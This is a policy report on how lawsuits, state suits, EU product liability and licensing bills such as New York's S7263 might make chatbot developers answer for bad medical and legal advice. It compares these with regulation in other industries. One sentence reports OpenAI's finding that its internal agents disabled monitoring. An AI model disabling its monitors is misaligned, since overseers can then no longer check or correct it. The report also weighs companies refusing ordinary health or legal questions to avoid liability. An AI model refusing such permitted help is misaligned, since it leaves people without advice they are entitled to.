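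OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Two months later Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that some of the protections did not work as intended. Its testers also found that ChatGPT couldn't or didn't detect which users were children, according to an Associated Press report in Arab News. The group asked OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe version. Common Sense Media campaigns for rules on children's AI and had earlier negotiated with OpenAI over a California ballot measure, so it is not neutral, but it did test the finished product.

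OpenAI told the Associated Press that the teen version reduces exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit content. The list does not include drug doses, though one of the deaths that state lawyers cite most often involved a teenager who asked about mixing drugs.

### What a lawsuit can make a developer pay for

American plaintiffs have several ways to sue a developer over bad advice. In a negligence claim, they must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict product liability, they do not have to prove carelessness but must show that the product was defective, either because a safer design was feasible or because the company failed to warn of a danger. A state attorney general can use consumer-protection law, which forbids deceptive or unfair business practices and usually carries a penalty for each violation.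 Under public nuisance law, which covers conditions that endanger the community, a court can order the company to end the danger.

Developers can object that a chatbot is a service, not a product, and that its words are speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025 the federal judge in the Garcia case let the product claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which the family had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court has decided either point. Causation is the harder problem in medical cases, because the user chose to follow the advice and was often already ill.

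Even a well-founded claim may not change a company's plans. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault in a chatbot's dosing answers injures 1,000 people a year, each losing $100,000, and that fixing it would cost $10 million a year. The harm is ten times the cost of the fix. If one victim in 100 sues and half of them win, the company pays $500,000 a year and saves money by leaving the fault alone. One in five victims would have to sue before the company broke even on the fix, which is unlikely because many people never learn that the chatbot was wrong.

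State penalties can close the gap. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If all 1,000 victims lived in Florida and a court counted each as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $10 million, which equals the cost of the fix, and no victim would have to sue. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, an amount Florida's maximum total would exceed at 101 violations.

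### Florida and eight other states

Nobody has won a judgment against a developer for bad medical or legal advice. The main suits are new, and their allegations are unproven.

| Who sued OpenAI | When | Main legal basis | Link to medical or legal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nippon Life | March 2026 | Interference with a contract, abuse of process, unlicensed practice of law | ChatGPT helped a claimant reopen a settled case |
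| Florida | June 2026 | Consumer protection, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance, fraudulent misrepresentation | Wrong medical, legal and tax answers |
| Scott Winters | July 2026 | Negligence, unauthorised practice of medicine | Advice that delayed care for blood clots |
| Eight other states | October 2026 | Consumer protection, public nuisance | Dangerous medical advice |
| Bowen Wan's parents | October 2026 | Wrongful death | A schedule for stopping a seizure drug |
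| California | November 2026 | Unfair competition, public nuisance | None; it concerns the testing of models |

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts the company's advertising with ChatGPT's performance. It reproduces social media posts that present ChatGPT as a way to manage one's health and alleges that the posts never disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. It lists lawyers whom courts fined for citing invented cases, and a tax answer that included the line "You do NOT need a CPA." It also cites the death of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager whose parents allege that ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine kratom, a herbal supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax.

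Florida cites the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues as evidence that ChatGPT is medically unreliable. Its complaint says, not quite accurately, that the AI misdiagnosed people as often as they would have misdiagnosed themselves. In the trial, people using chatbots were worse than the control group at naming a condition, but they reached the wrong conclusions themselves, often after the chatbot had mentioned the right condition. OpenAI's lawyers will probably point this out and add that the company has since retired the model tested.

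The deception claim may also be easy to satisfy. If the violation is that the advertisements don't mention errors, OpenAI could add a sentence to them and leave the model alone. The negligence and strict liability counts are more demanding, because a finding that the design was defective would put pressure on OpenAI to change the model's answers. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports ten counts in all.

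On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gave false medical advice and lacked proper warnings, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said it would be foolish to wait for Congress, where more than 150 AI bills had been introduced and most had not reached a committee vote. The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Arkansas also wants limits on testing advanced AI and on models that improve themselves, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*.

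OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. It said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". The Associated Press pointed to another difficulty for the states: all their allegations may predate the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

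Winters's suit goes further than the states' on medical advice because it claims ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence. According to Tech Justice Law, the chatbot diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and drew up a recovery plan. It also allegedly told him his condition would not count as serious until he had 8 to 10 more episodes. His doctors said the resulting immobility probably caused the clots. If a jury believes them, he will have better evidence of causation than most plaintiffs.

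### California and Nippon Life

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not cover. Attorney General Rob Bonta instead relied on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which long predates chatbots and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged conduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI said the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

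OpenAI had already tightened its tests, promising more isolated environments and closer monitoring in August. Bonta opened his investigation in September, so neither it nor the suit can have prompted that promise. The attack and the publicity around it are better explanations.

The Nippon Life suit is the only one of these about legal advice alone, and the plaintiff is an insurer, not Graciela Dela Torre, the person ChatGPT advised. The insurer wants $300,000 for the cost of answering her filings and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI blames people who misuse ChatGPT. If Dela Torre had sued, she would have had to prove that she would have done better without the chatbot. Litigants who rely on invented citations would have to prove the same thing, which may be why an insurance company with its own lawyers sued first.

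In October 2025, OpenAI revised its usage policies to bar people from using its services for tailored medical or legal advice without the involvement of a licensed professional. When news reports took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering such questions, Karan Singhal, who leads the company's health work, replied that "model behavior remains unchanged". The revision may still help OpenAI argue that a user broke its rules.

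### Software becomes a product in the European Union

The EU is about to make some of these claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. To decide this, courts consider how the company presented the product and how people could foreseeably use it.

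Claimants usually struggle to get evidence about a model because the company holds the training records and test results. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose evidence once the claimant has a plausible case, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Developers remain responsible for defects caused by later updates. If a hospital's symptom checker uses a defective model, the model's developer can be liable alongside the company that sells the symptom checker.

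It is uncertain whether a wrong answer counts as a defect. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was unrelated to the paper it was printed on.

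A chatbot company's drug schedules are probably not in the same position, because the software itself composes the advice for one person, and composing answers is its purpose. The company could claim otherwise, and national courts will have to decide, which may take years.

The directive will do little for people who receive bad legal advice, because it compensates death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. A tenant who lost a home because a chatbot invented a court case would normally get nothing. Models already on the market on 9 December stay under the old rules unless the developer modifies them substantially, and it is unclear how much retraining would count as a substantial modification.

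### What safety laws add to a lawsuit

A law regulating AI developers could help injured users, even if it never mentioned them, by giving courts a standard of care. In many American states, a plaintiff can use a defendant's breach of a safety statute to establish negligence if the statute was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of harm. A patient who took the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice would fail this test under SB 53, because the legislature wrote it to prevent catastrophes. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 also lost liability provisions before it passed.

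Florida's complaint disclaims any federal claim but cites federal children's privacy rules to help show what decent conduct would be. A state with a law on medical answers could cite that law in the same way.

Developers' published documents help plaintiffs more than the statutory duties do. Wan's parents use the Model Spec to argue that OpenAI protected copyright more firmly than patients. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October report that its internal agents had disabled monitoring, and claims that the company's public safety promises were deceptive. SB 53 makes large developers publish more such promises. If one about drug doses were false, a state could sue over it under consumer-protection law, even though SB 53's own penalties would not apply.

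The confidential incident reports are less useful to plaintiffs, and even an attorney general can struggle to get the facts. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the state's complaint, which calls OpenAI's response to California's subpoenas "just a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. In Europe, where developers probably must report even a single death, a claimant could ask a court to order disclosure of the report.

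Liability also gives companies a reason to publish less. If a developer tested its chatbot on asthma emergencies and published a 50% error rate, later plaintiffs could use the result as evidence that the company knew about the problem. A law requiring developers to run such tests and publish the results would prevent them from avoiding the test or withholding the result, which is a good argument for having both disclosure rules and lawsuits.

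### Named harms and general duties

In the cases reviewed here, pressure over a specific harm changed chatbot outputs more than a general duty to manage risk did. Grok's public image editing changed within weeks of the scandal over it, and OpenAI retrained its model to handle conversations about suicide and psychosis after its failures in those areas became public. No comparable change has followed SB 53, which imposes a general duty.

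Part of the apparent gap between enforcement and general duties isn't real, though. Authorities tend to act once a harm has become a scandal, when the company has other reasons to fix it. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days in April 2025, without being ordered to. Most of its improvements to medical answers over the years also came before any state sued over them. The effects of general duties are also harder to measure, because these duties aim to prevent rare disasters, and a prevented disaster leaves no change in outputs to count.

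Authorities have also mostly obtained restrictions. China's political targets led chatbots to refuse questions, Character.AI shut teenagers out of open-ended chat, and X blocked a kind of image editing. Refusing is always right when someone requests sexualised pictures of real people, but it can cause harm when someone asks about chest pain or an eviction notice. A company facing nine state lawsuits over dangerous medical advice may still find refusal the easiest defence. The main risk of using lawsuits to improve advice is that companies will refuse to give it, and none of the cases so far shows whether this will happen.

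In August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram in an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, which shows that attorneys general can bargain over how a product works. In a settlement with OpenAI, they could ask for a test that, like the Chinese standard, sets limits in both directions. It would cap the share of emergencies the chatbot may miss and the share of ordinary health questions it may refuse. Someone other than OpenAI would have to run the test, on the finished product and in long conversations.

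## What similar duties achieved in other industries

Factories, food producers, airlines, drug companies and car makers have worked for decades under duties much like those AI developers now face, so researchers have had time to compare places and firms with and without those duties. They can't yet do this for the AI laws. The results range from large gains to none and depend a good deal on the kind of duty.

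A planning duty makes a company identify its risks, write down how it will control them and follow the plan. A disclosure duty makes it publish information or report incidents. A performance duty sets a result that the product or factory must achieve and leaves the method to the company. California's SB 53 imposes a planning duty by requiring a safety framework, and disclosure duties by requiring transparency and incident reports. None of the three state laws imposes a performance duty. China's refusal targets are performance duties, and the EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks comes close to being one.

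*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that planning duties suit AI best because people use general-purpose models for too many things. A regulator that sets one design or one test for everybody has to know in advance what the product will do. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) had already found, from food safety, industrial safety and pollution, that planning duties can work when firms differ widely and a regulator can't easily monitor results. *Leashes, not guardrails* makes an exception for clear and specific risks. A law could, for example, require a chatbot to give crisis-line details to anyone who asks how to harm themselves, and leave the rest to the company's plan.

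### Plans for chemicals, food and oil platforms

In the 1990s, 14 American states made factories write plans for reducing toxic chemicals. Massachusetts, for example, required only the plan, without capping emissions or prescribing equipment. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used records on just over 31,000 factories to compare those that had to plan with those that didn't. Factories that had to plan cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. They cut releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable factories, according to Coglianese and Nash in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*.

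Coglianese and Nash explain why a plan can help even if it doesn't commit a firm to any specific action. Looking for improvements costs money, so firms leave some cheap ones undiscovered until a law makes them look. Chatbots probably have cheap improvements of this kind too, such as the new instructions in Google's Fitbit trial.

The factories reported their own releases, which is the main weakness in this evidence. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on pollution prevention plans, points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulator can verify them. Some of the measured fall could therefore come from a change in reporting.

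The gains may also fade. The National Academy of Sciences' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a review of rules for oil platforms and pipelines, cites a concern raised by Bennear and others that firms fix the easy problems and then let planning become paperwork. *Does Pollution Prevention Reduce Toxic Releases?* found that voluntary measures substantially reduced factories' releases, but that the effect disappeared within four to five years. Factories that kept adding measures kept their releases lower. A developer could likewise make real improvements while writing its first safety framework and few afterwards.

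Planning can also get credit for improvements firms were making anyway. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal programme in 1998 and had smaller environmental impacts than in 1992. Coglianese and Nash report that many of those improvements came before the programme began. Crediting SB 53 for OpenAI's published health scores would be the same mistake.

American regulators require producers of meat, seafood and juice to use a planning system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A producer lists the points where contamination could enter, controls and monitors each one, and corrects any failure. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found fewer foodborne illnesses after the requirement took effect. Food is an encouraging precedent for medical advice because the plans address a known harm that happens often enough for researchers to count.

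Safety rules for oil platforms are closer to SB 53, because they also require plans meant to prevent rare disasters. After the Piper Alpha disaster in 1988, Britain began requiring a "safety case" for each offshore installation, a document that shows how the operator will identify and control major hazards. The regulator has to accept the safety case before work starts, whereas California does not approve a developer's framework. Britain's offshore safety division employs about 125 people for roughly 320 installations, and its staff visit platforms for extended periods to see whether operators follow their plans.

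The National Academy of Sciences cautions that the effects of such plans are hard to measure, because disasters are rare and most large operators already had safety systems. It also observes that reducing ordinary injuries on a platform may do little to prevent an explosion. The question for SB 53 is whether work to prevent disasters also reduces ordinary harm. That is the reverse of the offshore case, but the offshore experience is still a reason not to assume that work to reduce one kind of harm also reduces another.

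Thresholds can also encourage firms to avoid the rules. Some small firms covered by chemical planning rules moved hazardous chemicals off site to get below the regulated amount, and stored some of them unsafely. A developer could similarly train a model with just under 10^26 operations.

### The restaurant grades

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene letter grades to display to customers. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for foodborne illness afterwards fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. They also compared these admissions with those for other digestive disorders. Nearly 30 places, including New York City, have since adopted grades, and officials or commentators cited the 20% figure in 61% of the local debates that later researchers identified.

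Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader had wanted to run a randomised trial of restaurant grading in Seattle. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), they extended the Los Angeles data, which had covered 1995 to 1999, and found that Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history just before the grades were introduced. Cases then fell across the region, which includes neighbouring Orange County, where restaurants have not been graded in modern times.

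| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles County | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grading starts in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Between 1997 and 1999, cases fell by 41% in Los Angeles and 46% in Orange County. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other southern counties, none of which had changed its grading policy, and found apparent benefits about as large as those in Los Angeles.

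Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles did fall relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant, and suggested that the grades might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, since some chains operate in several counties, but the outbreak explains the figures better. The grades would have to have affected the neighbouring counties as strongly as Los Angeles, and cases were already falling before 1998.

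The reanalysis does not change the 2003 study's other findings. Restaurants' inspection scores rose by about 5%, and customers began to favour restaurants with better grades. So publishing grades may well have changed what restaurants did for inspectors, but there is no reliable evidence that fewer people fell ill. Similarly, a developer that had to publish its chatbot's scores on a medical test might raise those scores more than it improved its users' health.

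The salmonella outbreak bears on whether to regulate AI developers or the companies that deploy their models. Its major cause appears to have been contamination at one large egg ranch. Egg producers responded by testing for salmonella, vaccinating hens and adopting hazard-control plans, which Ho and colleagues think probably did much to end the outbreak. A restaurant could protect its own customers by cooking eggs thoroughly, but the ranch could protect customers at every restaurant it supplied. Similarly, a developer can correct a training fault for every company that uses its model. However, the egg producers acted because the outbreak threatened their business. AI developers may face less of that pressure, because few patients or hospitals could trace a wrong answer to a model's training as investigators traced the eggs.

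Grades work better when people see them while they are choosing. *Digitizing Disclosure*, based on work with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that showing hygiene scores on Yelp cut customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. A warning about the worst restaurants cut it by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive another. AI developers put their models' scores on health tests in long technical documents that few patients read. The nearest equivalent to the Yelp warning would be a notice in the chat that the model often misjudges a particular kind of emergency.

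Even outside inspectors can produce poor information. The Transparency Policy Project describes inflated restaurant grades in San Diego and inconsistent scores in New York. Published scores can also lead providers to avoid difficult cases. Ho and colleagues cite a study which concluded that report cards for heart surgery made people worse off overall because of how hospitals selected patients. A chatbot company could similarly improve its published error rate by refusing the hardest questions.

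### Confidential reports from pilots

Aviation regulators look for problems themselves, but they also depend on people to report their own mistakes. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others describe mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it promptly. Coglianese and Crum mention a separate system at the agency that takes anonymous reports of pilots who seem dangerous or impaired.

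Aviation's reporting system makes it safer to report a mistake than to hide it. SB 53 makes reports confidential but does not protect developers from penalties for what they disclose. Aviation workers are also trained to recognise near misses, while patients are not.

There is no good figure for how many lives aviation's confidential near-miss reports have saved. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, and no comparable country had the same aviation system without the reports. The American regulator of offshore drilling has since set up a confidential near-miss system, run by the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. The National Academy of Sciences thinks that data from this system could show which small failures tend to precede disasters, and that the regulator could then set limits on those failures.

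### The side effects that doctors don't report

Several countries began collecting reports of drug side effects in the 1960s, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Such reports are still the main way of monitoring new medicines, according to *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*. American drug companies must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days of learning of a serious side effect that the label doesn't list. SB 53 also gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

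Most adverse drug reactions never reach a regulator. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a review in which up to 94% of the reactions researchers found by monitoring hospitals and general practices had gone unreported. Even severe reactions are often missed. In toxic epidermal necrolysis, which is usually caused by drugs, large areas of skin die and peel away. Canada had 674 episodes over six years, and doctors reported 4% of them to the national programme. On one hospital ward, staff had formally reported 2 of 146 side effects, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions in a Tertiary Care Emergency Medicine Ward*. An Australian hospital did better, reporting 71.6% of its severe skin reactions.

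Because 94% of cases go unreported, the number of reports is a poor measure of trends. If doctors become more careful and report 9 cases in every 100 instead of 6, the count rises by half although no more patients have come to harm. The summaries that California must publish from 2027 will have the same weakness, and so will any European count of deaths linked to chatbots.

Reports of side effects are still valuable because a few can be enough to reveal an unusual danger. When several patients on a new drug develop a rare skin disease, someone will suspect the drug. Harm from chatbot advice is rarely so distinctive. If a man dies at home after a chatbot attributes his chest pain to heartburn, his death will look to the certifying doctor like that of any other man who waited too long to get help. Doctors also know which drugs a patient took but usually not which chatbot the patient asked.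 Reporting of chatbot harm could therefore be even less complete than reporting of side effects, unless doctors start asking patients about chatbots.

### Safety standards for cars

The first federal safety standards for American vehicles took effect in 1968. They set performance duties for features such as seat belts, door locks and side-impact protection, and have the largest measured benefit of all the rules in this section. In its latest assessment (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths and 49 million injuries from 1968 to 2019, according to Collision Repair Mag, a trade magazine. The agency values the benefits at $17.3 trillion and the costs at about $1 trillion.

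The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) summarises an earlier assessment that broke the total down by technology. It estimated that safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them (329,715) through seat belts. That period starts eight years before the standards did, so the total includes lives saved by technologies that car makers had introduced before the law required them. Seat belts also depend on drivers wearing them, and NHTSA did not estimate the effect of efforts to change drivers' behaviour, such as persuading them to buckle up.

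The estimated number of deaths averted depends heavily on assumptions about what would have happened without the rules. Jensen reports that Leon Robertson, an injury epidemiologist, estimated that federal and state policies averted 5.8 million deaths between 1968 and 2015, nearly ten times NHTSA's earlier figure. Robertson included the enforcement of seat-belt and drink-driving laws, and concluded that annual deaths would have reached the hundreds of thousands without the policies. Both estimates imply a large benefit, but neither comes from an experiment.

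The best-known objection to vehicle safety rules came from the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers who feel safer take more risks, so extra crashes and pedestrian deaths cancel the gain to people inside the car. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* describes the statistical model behind NHTSA's estimates. The model can't test Peltzman's claim because it takes the number of crashes as given, using records of actual fatal crashes to estimate how many more people would have died without the technologies.

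The figures suggest that Peltzman's effect could not have cancelled the whole benefit. In 2012 there were 30,800 fatal crashes, and NHTSA estimated that the technologies saved 27,621 lives. If each fatal crash killed about one person, safer cars would have had to nearly double the number of life-threatening crashes to cancel that benefit. A smaller increase is quite possible, and would mean that NHTSA's estimate is too high.

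Chatbots may have a stronger version of this effect. A person who trusts a better chatbot may stop seeing a doctor, whereas the driver of a safer car still has to drive it. If a developer halves its error rate and twice as many people then act on the answers without checking, the same number of people follow a wrong answer, although many more follow a right one. A trial that gave people one chatbot session each would miss this, because trust takes time to grow.

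Crash testing combines safety standards with public disclosure of test results. The federal government began publishing comparative results in the late 1970s, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) started its own tests in 1995 to encourage designs that go beyond the federal rules, according to IIHS. In both programs, someone other than the manufacturer runs the tests and publishes the results, whereas AI developers mostly run their own health tests.

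### What the rules on makers needed

Across these industries, rules on the maker worked best when the harm could be measured, someone could check compliance, and the maker controlled what reached the user. Pounds of a chemical, salmonella cases and road deaths can all be counted. Factories, egg producers and car makers could each change the source of the harm before it reached the public. Voluntary programmes and published grades, where a firm could look better without reducing harm, have a much weaker record.

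Evidence from workplace inspections helps to isolate the effect of checking whether firms follow safety rules. California's workplace safety agency inspected some firms in dangerous industries at random. Over the next four years, those firms had 9.4% fewer injury claims and 26% lower compensation costs than similar uninspected firms. Because the inspections were random, the difference is unlikely to come from one group having been safer already. Coglianese and Nash report a related result from Boston's Charles River, where federal officials set a clean-water goal and inspected more closely. The researchers gave the enforcement much of the credit for the cleaner water.

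Pipeline regulators base each duty on what they understand about the cause of an accident. Corrosion has a known remedy, so American rules prescribe a treatment for steel pipes. Excess pressure can burst a pipe, so a formula sets the pressure limit and the company chooses the steel. Damage from digging depends on the location, so each company must write its own prevention plan. A law on medical chatbots could divide the problem in a similar way. It could prescribe what a chatbot must do when a user describes suicidal plans, set a maximum rate of missed emergencies, and let each company plan how to keep good behaviour from fading over long conversations, because nobody yet knows the best remedy for that.

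Coglianese and Crum doubt that performance tests can work for general-purpose models, since their uses are so varied. That is persuasive for a model as a whole but less so for a single task. They accept such tests for AI built for a narrow purpose, such as a car's braking system, and researchers have already written emergency cases with agreed answers for testing chatbots. But such tests are hard to design well. Official tests for child-resistant packaging kept children out of medicine bottles but led to bottles that many adults struggle to open. Similarly, a limit on missed emergencies alone could lead to a chatbot that tells every user to go to hospital. A company that knows the questions can also train its model to pass the test.

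### Medicines compared with chatbots

Medicines are the most instructive case because regulation covers every step between the maker and the patient. Before selling a drug, the maker has to show in trials that it is safe and effective for a particular use. The FDA approves the label, with its doses and warnings. A licensed doctor decides who should take the drug, and a pharmacist dispenses it. People at each step can catch some of the mistakes made at the others.

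Bowen Wan had all of these protections, but the chatbot's schedule bypassed them. OpenAI had no comparable duty to show beforehand that ChatGPT safely handled questions about stopping a drug.

| What a rule on the maker needs | Medicines | Chatbot medical advice | Chatbot legal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable harm | Hospitals record the reaction and often the drug, but doctors report few cases | The company holds the conversation and the hospital holds the outcome, and nobody links them | Courts record invented citations, but not claims that people never filed |
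| A regulator that can check | Trials before sale, for a named use | Fixed test cases are possible, but the results shift with the wording and the model version | Few tests exist, and the right answer often depends on the state |
| A maker that controls what reaches the user | Every pill is the same, but the doctor chooses the drug and dose | Strong in the developer's own app, weaker in rented models, very weak in downloaded ones | The same as for medical advice |

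The first problem with the analogy to drugs is that a general-purpose model has no list of intended uses. A drug company applies to sell a drug for epilepsy, for example, and the trials test it on people with epilepsy. If a regulator required trials only when a company claimed a medical use, most companies would avoid the claim while their chatbots went on answering medical questions. OpenAI would find the claim harder to avoid than most companies because of its advertising and its separate health product.

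AI models also change faster than drugs. Drug trials take years, but OpenAI retired GPT-4o within days of the Oxford trial's publication. Approval before release would have to rely on tests that take days and are repeated with each update. Those tests measure a chatbot's answers rather than what happens to patients.

In other respects, AI developers are better placed than drug companies and car makers to find and fix problems. Pfizer can't see a patient cutting pills in half, but OpenAI could search its records for conversations in which someone is coming off a seizure drug. A car maker has to persuade owners to bring in faulty cars, whereas a developer can replace the model in its own app without asking users. But if a clinic has downloaded a model and changed it, the developer is more like an ingredient supplier that doesn't know who bought its product.

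Legal advice has no close parallel in any of these industries, whose rules mostly prevent injury, illness and pollution. To test a chatbot on evictions, a regulator would first need an agreed set of right answers, but notice periods and filing deadlines vary by state and sometimes by city. A developer would have to get them right everywhere it sells the product and update the chatbot whenever a legislature changed one.

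## What bans on AI professional advice do

American states license doctors and lawyers to keep unqualified people from giving medical or legal advice, and several now apply the same idea to chatbots. The broadest proposal, a New York bill, would have made companies liable when their chatbots gave advice that only a licensed person may give. The laws that have passed are much narrower and cover products sold as therapy and chatbots that claim a professional title. They don't apply to most of ChatGPT's answers about seizure drugs or eviction notices.

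### New York's S7263

The bill's first draft, introduced in the Assembly in March 2025 and reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025), would have stopped chatbots from "providing any medical or psychological advice". The Senate version, S7263, followed in April and relied on licensing law instead. Its original text would have forbidden the company running a chatbot to let it give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime, or the unlicensed practice of law, if a person gave it. It covered professions including medicine, pharmacy, psychology, engineering and architecture. Anyone harmed could have sued for actual damages, and a company that broke the rule wilfully would also have paid the winner's legal fees. Telling users that they were talking to a machine would not have been a defence.

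If Washington State had had such a law, it would very probably have covered the schedule ChatGPT gave Bowen Wan, because planning a patient's withdrawal from a prescription drug is a doctor's work. Her parents would still have had to prove that the schedule caused her death, but not that OpenAI was careless or that ChatGPT's design was defective.

The bill did not define "substantive", and the line is hard to draw. In the same reply, a chatbot can tell a tenant how many days' notice a landlord must give, as a book can, and then apply that number to the tenant's lease and say what to file, which looks much more like legal practice.

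The bill exempted developers that license their technology to the company running the chatbot. OpenAI would have been liable for ChatGPT, which it runs itself, but not for a tenants' rights assistant that a start-up built on a model licensed from OpenAI. The start-up alone would have been liable, even for training faults it could not correct. A weak rule on deployers alone can also make a product less safe, as the game between a developer and a deployer showed.

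The New York State Senate amended the bill on 26 May 2026, and the text no longer mentions substantive advice or private lawsuits. It would forbid an operator to "knowingly permit" its chatbot to impersonate a licensed professional, real or fictitious. A disclaimer would still be no defence, but an operator would not be liable if a user deliberately got round its safeguards. Only the attorney general could sue, for up to $15,000 a day. A single violation lasting a year could cost about $5.5 million, more than five times the cap for a single violation of California's SB 53.

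The new wording would probably not cover a case like Wan's. She knew she was talking to ChatGPT, and the published accounts do not describe it as claiming to be a doctor. A prosecutor could argue that drawing up a drug schedule amounts to impersonating a doctor, but "impersonate" normally requires some pretence.

The Senate sent the bill back to its Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, as it had in June 2025, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263*. The Assembly's version had reached its final reading stage four days earlier. The legislature then adjourned without either chamber passing the bill. The two-year session ends this month, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

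### Arguments about the ban

Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a Democrat from Queens, sponsors the bill. She argues in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (Gonzalez, 2026) that a person who poses as a doctor and gives advice that makes someone ill commits a crime, and that chatbots should meet the same standard. This is a good argument for the amended bill, which concerns posing as a professional. It does not fully support the original version, which would have applied even to a chatbot that told every user it was not a doctor.

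A New York State Bar Association committee supported the original bill but warned in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026) that covering so many professions at once could make the law hard to enforce and discourage legitimate uses of AI. The committee wanted the law to cover professions one at a time, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights were most at stake. The senators instead kept the whole list of professions and narrowed the conduct the bill covered.

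Critics mostly objected that people would lose cheap help. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who also runs an AI company, argued in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) that companies would disable anything close to legal assistance, and that people without lawyers would lose the most. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, likewise expected the threat of lawsuits to lead companies to filter or abandon health and legal chatbots. Both were predictions about a bill that was not in force. People without lawyers are also the largest group in the American court records of invented citations, so chatbots have often misled the people Roberts wants to protect.

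In *Reason*'s *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares chatbots to libraries, which nobody would order to remove their books on law or mental health. The comparison works for general information but is weaker for Wan's conversations, because a library book does not write a new schedule each time the reader asks to go lower. The article also suggests that the bill is protectionist, and notes that Gonzalez described the wider package of bills as protecting workers from their companies' use of AI. Lawyers do stand to gain from a ban on AI competitors, and AI companies stand to lose.

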